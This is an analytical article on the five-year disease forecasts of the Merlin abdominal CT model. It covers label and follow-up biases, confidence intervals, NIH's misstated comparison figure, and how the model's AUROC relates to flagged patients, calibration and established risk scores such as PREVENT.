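The tests that accompany a CT scan also affect which diseases doctors find. Hospital staff commonly do a blood test to check kidney function before injecting iodine contrast, which nearly all of the Stanford patients received. The test may reveal unsuspected kidney disease. Emergency departments and wards measure blood pressure too, and often blood sugar.

The scan itself can also prompt a diagnosis that is then counted as new disease. If a radiologist mentions a collapsed vertebra, the patient's doctor may order a DXA test, and a code for osteoporosis may follow a month later. The labeling rule would classify that patient as healthy at the time of the scan and as having progressed afterward. Calcium in the wall of the aorta raises a similar problem because it is already a sign of atherosclerosis at the time of the scan.

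Merlin could easily benefit from this because it was pretrained to match scans with radiologists' reports. Pretraining on reports improved the osteoporosis forecast far more than the others. This could be because Merlin got better at recognizing fragile bone, or because it got better at recognizing what leads radiologists to mention it. Comparing patients who progressed to osteoporosis and had bone loss mentioned in their reports with those who progressed without such a mention would help separate the two explanations.

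### Who stays in the data

Patients who stay healthy are usable only if their records cover the five years after the scan, but patients who develop the disease (progressors) need records only until the diagnosis. Progressors therefore make up too large a share of the usable patients.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people without diabetes, 100 would be diagnosed within five years, so the true risk is 10%. Half of the 1,000 leave Stanford for reasons unrelated to diabetes, and both the departures and the diagnoses are spread evenly over the five years. Of the 900 who stay free of diabetes, 450 have complete records and count as healthy. Of the 100 who develop it, 50 stay at Stanford, and about 25 of the other 50 receive their diagnosis code before they leave. The team would therefore have about 75 progressors and 450 healthy patients, and the apparent risk would be 14%. If four in five people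 left, the apparent risk would be 25%.

A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate risk for ordinary patients. The data also overrepresent early diagnoses, which are the most likely to reflect disease that was already present at the time of the scan. In the first version of the example, the records would capture about 95% of the diagnoses made in the first year after the scan but only about 55% of those made in the fifth.

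About four in five of the scans available for fine-tuning Merlin probably had no usable label for a given disease, because the patient already had the diagnosis or left the records too early. The fine-tuning examples had to come from outside the pretraining and validation sets, so they likely came from the 5,137 scans in the original test set. The team used 60% of the examples for training, or about 3,080 scans if all 5,137 entered the split. But each disease had only between 515 and 640 usable training examples, including those from patients who later developed it.

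The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. A patient with advanced cancer is unlikely to live another five years, so will rarely enter the healthy class, but can become a progressor with one new diagnosis code next month. Signs of advanced cancer would then be associated with "progression" in the training data, whether or not they are related to diabetes or osteoporosis. The opposite bias is also possible, since people who still come to a university hospital after five years may be sicker than those who no longer need it. Blankemeier and colleagues discuss limits such as their use of a single graphics processor and the shortage of models to compare with, but not follow-up or the use of codes as labels.

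Scan dates may also differ between progressors and healthy patients. For a scan from October 2018, a healthy label requires records up to October 2023. If the team extracted its records before then, the latest scans could come from progressors but not from healthy patients. A new scanner or a change in the contrast protocol during the years of scanning could then help the model tell the two groups apart.

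The CT study behind the RSNA press release used a different population: 32,166 people who had comprehensive health screening between 2012 and 2015 under a South Korean workplace safety law (Drug Topics, 2024). Of these, 27,298 (85%) had no diabetes at the start and remained under observation until December 2022. They came for a checkup rather than because of pain or an emergency, so illness had much less influence on who had a scan. For the same reason, the Korean results are less informative about the inpatients and emergency patients who make up most of Stanford's collection.

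## How accurate were the forecasts, and what would they mean for a patient?

Merlin did best on osteoporosis, with an AUROC of 0.80, and worst on diabetes, with 0.72. The table compares Merlin with the image-only network when both were fine-tuned on all the available labels. Blankemeier and colleagues started the image-only network only from weights learned on photographs.

| Disease | Progressors in training | Healthy patients in training | Merlin: AUROC (95% interval) | Image-only network: AUROC (95% interval) |
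|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 | 513 | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) |
| Diabetes | 80 | 474 | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) |
| Hypertension | 111 | 404 | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) |
| Ischemic heart disease | 69 | 518 | 0.76 (0.72–0.79) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 136 | 504 | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |
| Osteoporosis | 68 | 527 | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |
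| Average | | | 0.757 (0.743–0.772) | 0.71 (0.70–0.73) |

The intervals for osteoporosis and diabetes only just touch, so osteoporosis is probably easier to forecast than diabetes. The other four results are too close together to rank. Blankemeier and colleagues reported the same figures in the 2024 version of the manuscript.

### How much did pretraining help?

The team also fine-tuned two networks without any pretraining, and repeated every run with about a tenth of the labels.

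| Network | Average AUROC, all labels | Average AUROC, a tenth of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer, no pretraining | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| ResNet152, no pretraining | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| ResNet152, photographs only | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Merlin | 0.757 | 0.708 |

When all the labels were used for training, starting from a network pretrained on photographs raised the average by about 0.07 over an untrained network. Merlin's pretraining on scans, reports and codes added a little under 0.05 more. Most of the improvement therefore came from pretraining on photographs of everyday things, which anyone can download.

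Merlin did about as well with a tenth of the labels as the image-only network did with all of them, which is an advantage for a hospital with few suitable patients. Blankemeier and colleagues conclude that fewer than 25 progressors are enough to build a model of future risk. This is true for each disease separately, but all 73 progressors across the six diseases influenced the shared network.

Results from so few patients are also erratic. With a tenth of the labels, the version of Merlin pretrained only on diagnosis codes scored 0.47 for hypertension, slightly worse than guessing. For ischemic heart disease it scored 0.75, above both the full Merlin's 0.70 and its own 0.74 with all the labels. A different draw of nine or ten patients who developed the disease could easily have changed these rankings.

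Diabetes is the exception, because pretraining of any kind made no visible difference. With all the labels, the Swin Transformer scored 0.73 and the untrained ResNet152 scored 0.74, compared with Merlin's 0.72. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the results don't show that pretraining did harm. The Swin Transformer scored 0.52 on ischemic heart disease, which is close to guessing, so being a good network in general can't explain its diabetes result. Perhaps the relevant sign is something coarse, such as the amount of fat in the abdomen, which even a small network can learn from 80 examples.

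All these comparisons are between networks that the team trained itself. NIH described the competing models as state of the art and specialized in each type of task, but for the forecast the "other model" was the image-only version of Merlin's own network. The team compared Merlin with CT models from Google and Microsoft only on recognizing present findings and phenotypes. The forecasting results also don't include the group's own 2022 model, a clinical risk score or a radiologist's forecast. Without a radiologist's forecast for comparison, they don't establish NIH's suggestion that Merlin detects features "lost to human eyes."

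### Where does NIH's 68% come from?

NIH reported 75% for Merlin and 68% for the other model, an image-only network. The manuscript gives averages of 0.757 for Merlin and 0.71 for the image-only network when it had all the labels. The comparison should therefore be 76% against 71%, a gap of about 5 percentage points instead of 7.

The error probably comes from a sentence in which Blankemeier and colleagues write that Merlin outperforms the image-only network "by 7%". This is a relative gain, since 0.757 divided by 0.71 is 1.07. Someone who mistook it for percentage points could subtract 7 from 75 and get 68. NIH may instead have used the image-only network's score of 0.68 when trained on a tenth of the labels, and so compared it with a version of Merlin trained on about ten times as many.

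The manuscript's other percentage confirms that the gains are relative. With a tenth of the labels, Merlin scored 0.708 and outperformed the image-only network by 4.4%. If that gain is relative, the image-only network scored 0.678, which matches the reported 0.68, whereas a gain of 4.4 percentage points would put its score at 0.664.

### Are the intervals too narrow?

The confidence intervals for the single diseases extend about 0.03 to 0.04 in each direction. The team calculated them by drawing 1,000 random samples from the test set, with replacement, and computing the AUROC for each. The width of the intervals depends mainly on the number of progressors in the test set, which the manuscript doesn't give. However, 60% of the examples went into training, 20% into validation and 20% into testing, so the test set should have a third as many progressors as the training set, or between 23 and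 45 per disease.

This is too few for such narrow intervals. The following check is not in the manuscript. It uses the Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (P × N)

A is the AUROC, P is the number of progressors in the test set, and N is the number of healthy patients. Q₁ is the chance that two random progressors both score higher than one random healthy patient, and the formula approximates it as A / (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random progressor scores higher than both of two random healthy patients, and the formula approximates it as 2A² / (1 + A).

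For osteoporosis, A is 0.80, P is 23 and N is 176, so Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The top of the fraction is 0.16 + 22 × 0.027 + 175 × 0.071, or about 13.2, and the bottom is 4,048, which gives a standard error of 0.057. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.11, each way, so it would run from 0.69 to 0.91 instead of 0.76 to 0.84.

*GreenRFM* (2026), a later paper that presents another radiology model, reused Merlin's five-year data and describes them as 2,488 scans: 656 for training, 589 for validation and 1,243 for testing. By this count, half of the scans would be test scans, rather than a fifth. The training count is consistent with Merlin's largest group of usable training examples, which has 640 scans and is for cardiovascular disease. If the test set has the same proportion of progressors as the training set, it contains about 130 to 260 progressors per disease.

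| Disease | Reported interval | Progressors with a 20% test set | Calculated interval | Progressors with 1,243 test scans | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | ±0.035 | 30 | ±0.103 | 171 | ±0.043 |
| Diabetes | ±0.040 | 27 | ±0.115 | 152 | ±0.048 |
| Hypertension | ±0.035 | 37 | ±0.097 | 210 | ±0.041 |
| Ischemic heart disease | ±0.035 | 23 | ±0.118 | 131 | ±0.049 |
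| Cardiovascular disease | ±0.030 | 45 | ±0.089 | 258 | ±0.037 |
| Osteoporosis | ±0.040 | 23 | ±0.112 | 129 | ±0.047 |

With the larger test set, the calculated intervals are close to the reported ones, and rounding and the formula's approximations could explain the remaining gap. The stated 60/20/20 split is therefore probably wrong for this task, and the reported intervals are probably about right. Based on the same numbers, 2,488 of the 5,137 scans held back from pretraining, nearly half, seem to have had a usable label for at least one disease. With a 60% training share, only about one in five would have had a usable label for any given disease.

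Repeated scans of the same patient could still make the intervals somewhat too narrow. The 5,137 scans come from 3,667 patients, an average of 1.4 scans each. If the team resampled scans rather than patients, it treated two scans of one person as independent evidence. In the worst case, where a second scan adds no information, the intervals should be about 18% wider.

It would be more serious if one patient's scans were in both the training and the test set, because the network could then recognize the person's anatomy or surgical clips and repeat the label it had learned. For pretraining, Blankemeier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that multiple scans from one patient exist in a single split, but the 2026 version of the manuscript states that they "do not exist in a single split". Nobody was in two groups, since the 11,010 patients in training, 3,644 in validation and 3,667 in testing add up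 to 18,321, the total number of patients. The team doesn't say whether it took the same precaution when it divided the scans for fine-tuning, though it probably did.

The interval for the average, 0.743 to 0.772, may be too narrow. It is almost exactly as wide as it would be if the six results came from six unrelated groups of patients, but the same patients appear in several of the tests, and a heart attack can count toward two of the diseases. If the errors in the six results had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the interval would extend 0.02 on each side of the average instead of 0.015. Merlin would probably still lead the image-only network, because both networks ranked the same patients, but the manuscript gives no significance test for that comparison.

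As with the ablations, none of these intervals accounts for chance variation in training. With a tenth of the labels, the Swin Transformer scored 0.43 for hypertension, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.48. Taken literally, this means it reliably ranked patients in the wrong order. It had probably learned a chance pattern from the only 11 patients in its training data who developed hypertension, since it scored 0.61 when trained with all the labels.

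### From an AUROC to flagged patients

A doctor can't act on a ranking of pairs and needs a cutoff score, above which the patient gets a further test or a conversation about risk. Sensitivity is the share of progressors above the cutoff, and specificity is the share of healthy patients below it. Blankemeier and colleagues report neither for the forecasts, so the example below depends on an assumption.

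Suppose that the risk scores, on a suitable scale, follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width. The curve for healthy patients is centered on 0 and the curve for progressors on d, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.757 gives a d of 0.985, so the average progressor scores about one standard deviation higher than the average healthy patient, and the curves overlap heavily. For a specificity of 80%, the cutoff must be at 0.842. The sensitivity is then Φ(0.985 − 0.842), or 56%.

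The number of flagged patients who become ill also depends on how common the disease is. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients without the diagnosis if 15% or 5% of them developed the disease within five years.

| | 15% develop the disease | 5% develop the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Progressors flagged | 84 | 28 |
| Progressors missed | 66 | 22 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 170 | 190 |
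| Healthy patients not flagged | 680 | 760 |
| Risk for a flagged patient | 33% | 13% |
| Risk for a patient without a flag | 9% | 3% |

A flagged patient's risk of developing the disease is the positive predictive value. In the first group, 84 of the 254 flagged patients develop the disease, or one in three, and in the second, 28 of 218 do, or about one in eight. A flag is useful in both groups because it more than doubles the patient's estimated risk, but most flagged patients will not be diagnosed within five years. Not being flagged is only mildly reassuring, because the model misses 44% of the patients who develop the disease.

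The higher rate is close to that in the Stanford data, where 16% of the usable training labels across the six diseases are for patients who went on to develop the disease. That share is probably larger than it would be among ordinary patients. The Korean screening study is a rough guide to the lower rate. In that study, 9% of participants developed diabetes during a median follow-up of 7.3 years, according to the medical news outlet ReachMD. At a constant yearly rate, that would be about 6% in five years.

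Changing the cutoff trades false alarms against missed cases. If the model flags only 10% of patients who stay healthy, it finds 38% of those who develop the disease, and the risk for a flagged patient rises to 40% in the first group and 17% in the second. To find 90% of patients who develop the disease, it would have to flag 62% of those who stay healthy.

The results also vary by disease. At 80% specificity, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 64% for osteoporosis and 49% for diabetes. For the image-only network, it gives 48%, based on an average AUROC of 0.71. With Merlin's pretraining, the model would therefore find about 12 more future cases per 1,000 patients at the higher rate and 4 more at the lower one, with the same number of false positives.

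Every patient would get six scores, each with its own chance of a false flag. If each output head flags 20% of healthy patients, someone who will develop none of the six diseases has a 74% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the flags are independent. If the heads always flag the same people, the chance is 20%. The actual chance must be between these figures, because the heads share one network and several of the diseases tend to occur together.

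The two bell curves are a convenient assumption, and other shapes can give the same AUROC. For example, 51% of progressors might have an unmistakable sign on the scan that no healthy patient has, while the other progressors look just like healthy patients. The AUROC would again be about 0.757, but every patient a doctor flagged for the sign would be a progressor. Osteoporosis might be a little like this, since some patients already have a collapsed vertebra. Sensitivity and specificity at a few cutoffs would show which case is closer to the truth.

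Merlin's results for phenotypes that were already present confirm that positive predictive value depends heavily on how common a condition is. For these phenotypes, the team also reported the AUPRC, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The most common quarter of the phenotypes affected 8.7% of patients on average, and the rarest quarter affected 0.6%. Merlin's AUROC was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.804 and 0.808, but its AUPRC was 0.290 for the common phenotypes and 0.050 for the rare ones. The manuscript gives no AUPRC for the forecasts.

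### Why "75% accurate" is wrong

In the examples above, a flagged patient has a 33% or 13% chance of becoming ill, but the "75% accuracy" in NIH's second text could lead a patient to think the chance is 75%. Yee's trade-press article, *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, describes the result better, as an average AUROC of 0.757.

In the first example, the model is right about 84 patients who develop the disease and 680 who stay healthy, or 76% of the 1,000 patients. This accuracy is close to 75% only by coincidence. In the second example, the model is right for 79% of patients. Predicting that everyone will stay healthy would be right more often, for 85% of patients in the first example and 95% in the second, but it would miss everyone who develops the disease.

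### Does a score of 0.30 mean a 30% risk?

Merlin's risk scores lie between 0 and 1, but they can be read as probabilities only if they are well calibrated, which means that about 30 of every 100 patients with a score near 0.30 go on to develop the disease. Researchers check this by sorting the test patients into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with the share who developed the disease. Blankemeier and colleagues report no such check for the forecasts.

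The scores are probably too high for ordinary patients, because 16% of the training labels belong to progressors. If that share were the only difference between the training data and a new group of patients, a simple correction would be possible:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the training data).

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a score of 0.40 gives odds of 0.67. If 5% of the new patients develop the disease, the second factor is 0.053 / 0.190, or 0.28. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 0.18, or a risk of 16%. Without the correction, the patient's estimated risk would be 40%.

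The correction can't fix other faults. For example, networks trained on few examples often overstate high risks and understate low ones. A hospital would have to compare the scores with its own patients' outcomes before quoting anyone a percentage.

### When is a forecast worth acting on?

Even a well-calibrated forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions than simpler policies, such as testing everyone or nobody. Net benefit measures this. It starts from the risk t at which a doctor and patient would consider the follow-up worthwhile. If they would accept a test at a risk of 20% but not below, they regard finding one progressor as worth four unnecessary tests. The formula, for n patients, is

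net benefit = (progressors flagged / n) − (healthy patients flagged / n) × t / (1 − t).

The next table applies it to the group in which 15% develop the disease, assuming the same bell curves and perfectly calibrated scores. The model flags everyone whose risk is above t. Each value is the number of progressors found per 1,000 patients, after a deduction for unnecessary tests. Testing nobody gives a value of 0.

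| Risk at which follow-up is worthwhile | Test everyone | Test flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105 | 109 |
| 20% | −63 | 41 |
| 50% | −700 | 5 |

The forecast helps most in the middle row, where follow-up is too expensive or unpleasant to offer to everyone but makes sense for patients at moderate risk. If follow-up makes sense only at a risk of 50% or more, the model flags only 15 progressors and 10 healthy patients, and misses the other 135 progressors. When follow-up is cheap and harmless, like measuring blood pressure, testing everyone is almost as good as using the model.

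The manuscript also contains no net benefit analysis of the forecasts. The team could calculate both calibration and net benefit from the 1,243 test scans and their labels, without any new training. The net benefit would still need adjusting to a realistic disease rate, because progressors are overrepresented in the test set too.

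## Does the scan add anything to age, sex and routine clinical data?

Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin's five-year forecasts only with those of other image models, so their results don't show whether the scan adds anything to age, sex and routine clinical data. The simplest comparison would be with a forecast based only on age and sex, which hospitals already have on file.

An abdominal scan shows a patient's sex, from the pelvic organs, and much of their build. It also gives a fair idea of age, because bones lose density, muscles shrink and calcium builds up in the aorta as people get older. All six diseases become more common with age, so a network that had learned only to estimate age from a scan would still rank patients by risk better than chance.

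How much better depends on how widely the patients' ages vary. Suppose that each extra year of age multiplies the odds of a disease by e^b, and that healthy patients' ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ years. Progressors' ages then follow the same curve, moved up by bσ² years, and age alone gives

AUROC = Φ(bσ / √2).

In the Stanford collection, σ is almost 20 years. If the odds double with every 14 years of age, b is 0.05, progressors are on average 20 years older than healthy patients, and the AUROC is 0.76, close to Merlin's average of 0.757. This calculation shows that age could account for much of Merlin's result, but it is only an illustration because the manuscript doesn't give separate ages for progressors and healthy patients.

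### How to test for added value

The standard test uses two models and one group of patients. The first model contains only clinical data, and the second contains the same data plus the scan's risk score. In a logistic regression, the second model would be

log odds = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × sex + β₃ × clinical score + β₄ × scan score,

and the first would leave out the last term. Researchers then compare the two AUROCs in patients who played no part in fitting either model. DeLong's test, a common method for this, estimates whether the difference could be due to chance, allowing for the fact that both models ranked the same people.

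The scan's own AUROC can't replace this test, because the result depends on how much the two sources of information overlap. If both scores follow bell curves, let d₁ be the distance between the average progressor and the average healthy patient on the clinical score, in standard deviations, and d₂ the same distance on the scan score. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores among patients with the same outcome. The best combination of the scores has a distance d, where

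d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the clinical score and the scan score each have an AUROC of 0.76, so both distances are 1.

| Correlation between the scores | AUROC of the combination | Gain over the clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The gain can even be zero, as when the scan score is just the clinical score with random noise added. For example, if the scan score has a distance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 with the clinical score, its own AUROC is a respectable 0.71, but the two scores together predict no better than the clinical score alone.

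A second kind of test looks at reclassification, meaning how individual patients' risks change when a new model replaces the old one. The net reclassification improvement (NRI) is

The net reclassification improvement (NRI) is the sum of two differences. Among patients who develop the disease, the first is the share whose predicted risk rises when the scan is added minus the share whose risk falls. Among patients who stay healthy, the second is the share whose risk falls minus the share whose risk rises.

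If the new model raises the predicted risk for 60 of 100 progressors and lowers it for the other 40, the first bracket is 0.20. If it lowers the predicted risk for 540 of 900 healthy patients and raises it for the other 360, the second is also 0.20, and the NRI is 0.40. The maximum is 2, so an NRI of 0.40 doesn't mean 40% of patients get a better estimate. This version of the NRI also ignores the size of each change, so a move from 10% to 10.1% counts as much as one from 10% to 40%, although only the larger one would affect treatment.

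### How good are the existing risk scores?

Doctors in the United States can estimate cardiovascular risk with PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, the basic version uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current treatment, with separate equations for women and men. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports on 6.6 million adults, about 212,000 of whom had a cardiovascular event. Across groups of patients not used to build the equations, the median C-statistic was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. The C-statistic is the equivalent of the AUROC for data in which the timing of events matters, and it uses the same scale.

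Comparing Merlin's AUROC for cardiovascular disease, 0.74, with these similar figures means very little, because the same equations can perform differently in different populations. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* applied the same PREVENT equations to about 79,000 people in China and found C-statistics of 0.737 for women and 0.685 for men.

Diabetes scores show an even larger difference, between women and men in a single study. *Automated Comprehensive CT Assessment of the Risk of Diabetes*, the Korean health screening study, includes two questionnaire scores, one from the American Diabetes Association (ADA) and one from Leicester in the United Kingdom. The ADA score reached 0.80 for women and 0.64 for men, and the Leicester score reached 0.78 for women and 0.65 for men.

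One likely reason is age. Among participants without diabetes at the first examination, the standard deviation of age was 8.6 years for women and 5.0 years for men. Using the formula above and odds that double every 14 years, age alone would give an AUROC of 0.62 for women and 0.57 for men in groups like these, compared with 0.76 in a group as varied in age as Stanford's. Merlin's patients were therefore easier to rank by risk than a group of 44-year-old office workers.

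PREVENT's figures also compare women only with women and men only with men, while Merlin's compare patients of both sexes together. PREVENT's figures therefore exclude any accuracy gained from knowing a patient's sex. The outcomes differ too, since PREVENT forecasts events such as heart attacks and Merlin forecasts the first appearance of a diagnosis code. A fair comparison requires two forecasts of the same outcome in the same patients.

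### Heart and artery disease

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues at Stanford made such a comparison for ischemic heart disease three years before Merlin appeared in *Nature*. They used contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans of people who had come to Stanford's emergency department with abdominal pain and had no earlier diagnosis of ischemic heart disease. The five-year forecast used 1,747 scans, 440 of which were followed by a new diagnosis. They kept a fifth of the scans for testing, about 350, including 88 future cases.

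The team used two established scores as baselines. The Framingham risk score estimates the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease from factors such as age, sex and cholesterol. The Pooled Cohort Equations, PREVENT's predecessor, estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. The team also trained its own models on the medical record, on a single CT slice at the third lumbar vertebra, and on the two combined.

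| Forecast based on | AUROC at 1 year | AUROC at 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham score | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Muscle density and fat distribution from the slice | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations plus these two measurements | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Medical record | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CT slice | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Medical record plus CT slice | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At five years, adding the CT slice to the medical record raised performance from 0.76 to 0.80. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues give no P value for this gain, so it is unclear whether it could be due to chance. The confidence intervals, 0.71 to 0.81 and 0.74 to 0.85, overlap heavily. The record and slice together outperformed the Pooled Cohort Equations by 0.07 (P = 0.03), but the record alone was already 0.03 better than the equations. At one year, the slice added only 0.01 to the record.

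The established scores were also at a disadvantage. Many patients lacked the laboratory results the scores require, and the team filled each gap with the median value, which makes different patients look alike. Both scores forecast ten-year risk, and neither was designed to forecast a diagnosis code. The record model, however, was trained on data from Stanford patients, could handle missing values and used 422 features, including earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. Age had the most influence on its forecasts.

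The missing results are also a reason to use the scan. If nobody has measured a patient's cholesterol, a forecast from an existing scan may be useful even if it would add nothing to a complete set of clinical data. The right baseline would then be a forecast from data already in the patient's record, such as the record model's. That model's five-year AUROC of 0.76 is the same as Merlin's for ischemic heart disease. The patients were different, so the match doesn't establish that the two models are equally accurate, but a forecast from Stanford's records alone might have done as well as Merlin.

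The two body measurements added nothing to the Pooled Cohort Equations. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues suggest that a single slice may miss calcium in the aorta, which was the strongest marker in a larger study from Wisconsin. That study, *Automated CT biomarkers for opportunistic prediction of future cardiovascular events and mortality* (Pickhardt, Graffy and colleagues, 2020), followed 9,223 generally healthy adults for a median of 8.8 years after a low-dose abdominal CT scan to screen for colorectal cancer. Their average age was 57. Software measured calcium in the aorta, muscle density, liver density, bone density and the ratio of deep to surface fat.

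For deaths within five years, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Forecast based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.499 |
| Framingham score | 0.688 |
| Aortic calcium | 0.743 |
| Aortic calcium plus Framingham score | 0.744 |
| Aortic calcium, muscle, liver and fat | 0.789 |
| The same four measurements plus Framingham score | 0.796 |

Adding the four measurements to the Framingham score raised its AUROC from 0.688 to 0.796, a large and statistically significant gain. The Framingham score added almost nothing to the scan. Pickhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern for cardiovascular events, defined as heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death. For events within two years in this cohort, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.71 for the Framingham score alone and 0.77 for the score and scan together.

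This is the best evidence that an abdominal scan contains information about cardiovascular risk beyond a clinical score, but it has weaknesses. The Framingham score predicts cardiovascular disease, not death from any cause. Its weights come from other patients, while Pickhardt and colleagues appear to have fitted the combinations of CT measurements to the same people they tested them on. They also report that age and sex added little to the CT measurements, but the same would be expected if the measurements largely reflected age, so this doesn't show how much the measurements add to age and sex. A model with only age and sex, fitted to the same deaths, would have been a more revealing baseline than the Framingham score.

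A 57-year-old man in the study shows how CT measurements can reclassify a patient's risk. His ten-year Framingham risk was low, at 5%, but he had more calcium in his aorta than 97% of the participants. A model using three of his CT measurements estimated his ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event at 67%, and he had a heart attack three years after the scan. Pickhardt and colleagues picked this case as an example, so it doesn't show how often such reclassifications are right.

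### A newer comparison with cardiac CT

PREVENT is a stronger baseline than the older scores. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT ranked patients better than the Pooled Cohort Equations in a sample representative of the US population, and that its estimated risks were closer to the actual ones. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (Gabriel, Kittisut and colleagues, 2026) compared PREVENT with an AI model for heart scans, using scans of 17,659 patients from 11 sites of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The study counted strokes, heart attacks, procedures to open or bypass coronary arteries, and deaths from any cause.

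Like Merlin, CARDINAL condenses a whole scan into an embedding, from which a second model forecasts events. It was trained on different targets, namely the volumes of the heart, lungs, aorta and heart muscle, and the amount of calcium in the coronary arteries. At ten years, it had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.665 for PREVENT and 0.653 for the coronary calcium score, an established measure of calcified plaque. The NRI against PREVENT was 0.98. A simpler model using 70 measurements of the shape of the heart and aorta had an AUROC of 0.826, not significantly worse than CARDINAL's.

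These ten-year figures come from only 833 of the 17,659 patients, those who had either an event within ten years or ten full years of records. An unusually high share of them, 59%, had an event, and the test set must have contained only about 170 of the 833. As with Merlin, scan dates may also differ between patients with and without an event. Those without an event needed ten years of follow-up, so their scans must come from the early part of the period from 2010 to 2023. An image model could detect the older scanners, whereas PREVENT could not.

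When Gabriel and colleagues instead counted everyone without a recorded event as event-free, CARDINAL's NRI against PREVENT's equation for total cardiovascular disease fell to 0.07. This method has the opposite fault, since patients who left the records also count as event-free. An analysis that used each patient's length of follow-up, which largely avoids both problems, gave C-statistics of 0.753 for CARDINAL and 0.622 for PREVENT. For events within one year, PREVENT had the highest AUROC.

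The mix of patients may also help explain PREVENT's low scores. Doctors often order a coronary calcium scan for people whose risk is uncertain after a clinical assessment, and such a group contains few people whom PREVENT would rate as very low or very high risk. That narrower range would make these patients harder to rank by risk than the general population.

CARDINAL received no information about age, sex or blood pressure, so Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the images carry independent prognostic information. But the images themselves still contain information about age. The study compared CARDINAL with PREVENT but didn't combine them, so it shows that a heart scan can rank these patients better than PREVENT, but not how much the scan would add to it. The results also don't carry over to Merlin, because an abdominal scan shows only the lower part of the heart.

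### Diabetes

The Korean study compared CT measurements with the two diabetes questionnaires in 27,298 participants without diabetes at the start, of whom 2,456 later developed it. The team used results from participants' regular blood tests to define diabetes, which makes the outcome more reliable than a diagnosis code. The scans were done without contrast, as part of PET/CT cancer screening.

| Forecast based on | C-statistic, men | C-statistic, women |
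|---|---|---|
| ADA score | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Leicester score | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Body mass index | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Visceral fat | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Visceral fat, muscle area, liver fat and aortic calcium | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The software measured visceral fat, the fat around the abdominal organs, at the third lumbar vertebra and divided it by the square of the person's height. For men, this measure predicted diabetes significantly better than both questionnaires, but only 0.02 better than body mass index, which requires just a scale and a measuring tape. For women, neither visceral fat nor the combination was significantly better than the ADA score, but the incidence rate implies that only about 90 women developed diabetes, too few to detect a difference of this size. RSNA's *Routine CT Screening Can Identify Diabetes Risk* (2024) states that the markers "outperformed traditional risk factors" without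 mentioning that the evidence is much weaker for women.

Even after adjustment for age, the quarter of men with the most visceral fat developed diabetes at about five times the rate of the quarter with the least. But the team didn't add the CT measurements to a questionnaire score or to body mass index, so the study doesn't show how much they would improve predictions based on either one.

The main table of forecasts also leaves out the strongest competing predictors, fasting glucose and hemoglobin A1c. All participants had both measured, but neither questionnaire uses them. Someone whose values are just below the threshold for diabetes is clearly at high risk, so a clinic would want to know whether visceral fat improves a forecast that already includes these values.

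Merlin looks even less likely to add to routine clinical data. Its diabetes forecast is the weakest of the six, and if that forecast relies mainly on the amount of abdominal fat, a patient's weight and height might provide much of the same information.

### Forecasts that need no scan

Hospitals could also forecast disease from the sequence of diagnoses in a patient's record. Delphi-2M, for example, learns from medical histories how diseases tend to follow one another, and can simulate how a person's health might develop over many years. Such a model could cover every patient with a record, including the many who never have a CT scan.

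The scan's advantage over simpler data may be small. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek, 2026) notes that studies of recent disease-forecasting models trained on richer data have reported only incremental improvements over age and sex. The paper used 13 years of Austrian hospital diagnoses to forecast 131 groups of diseases over the next five years in 1.7 million people. It compared a baseline of age and sex, a second baseline that added the Elixhauser score (a weighted count of 31 conditions), and a model that combined age and sex with an embedding of the patient's history.

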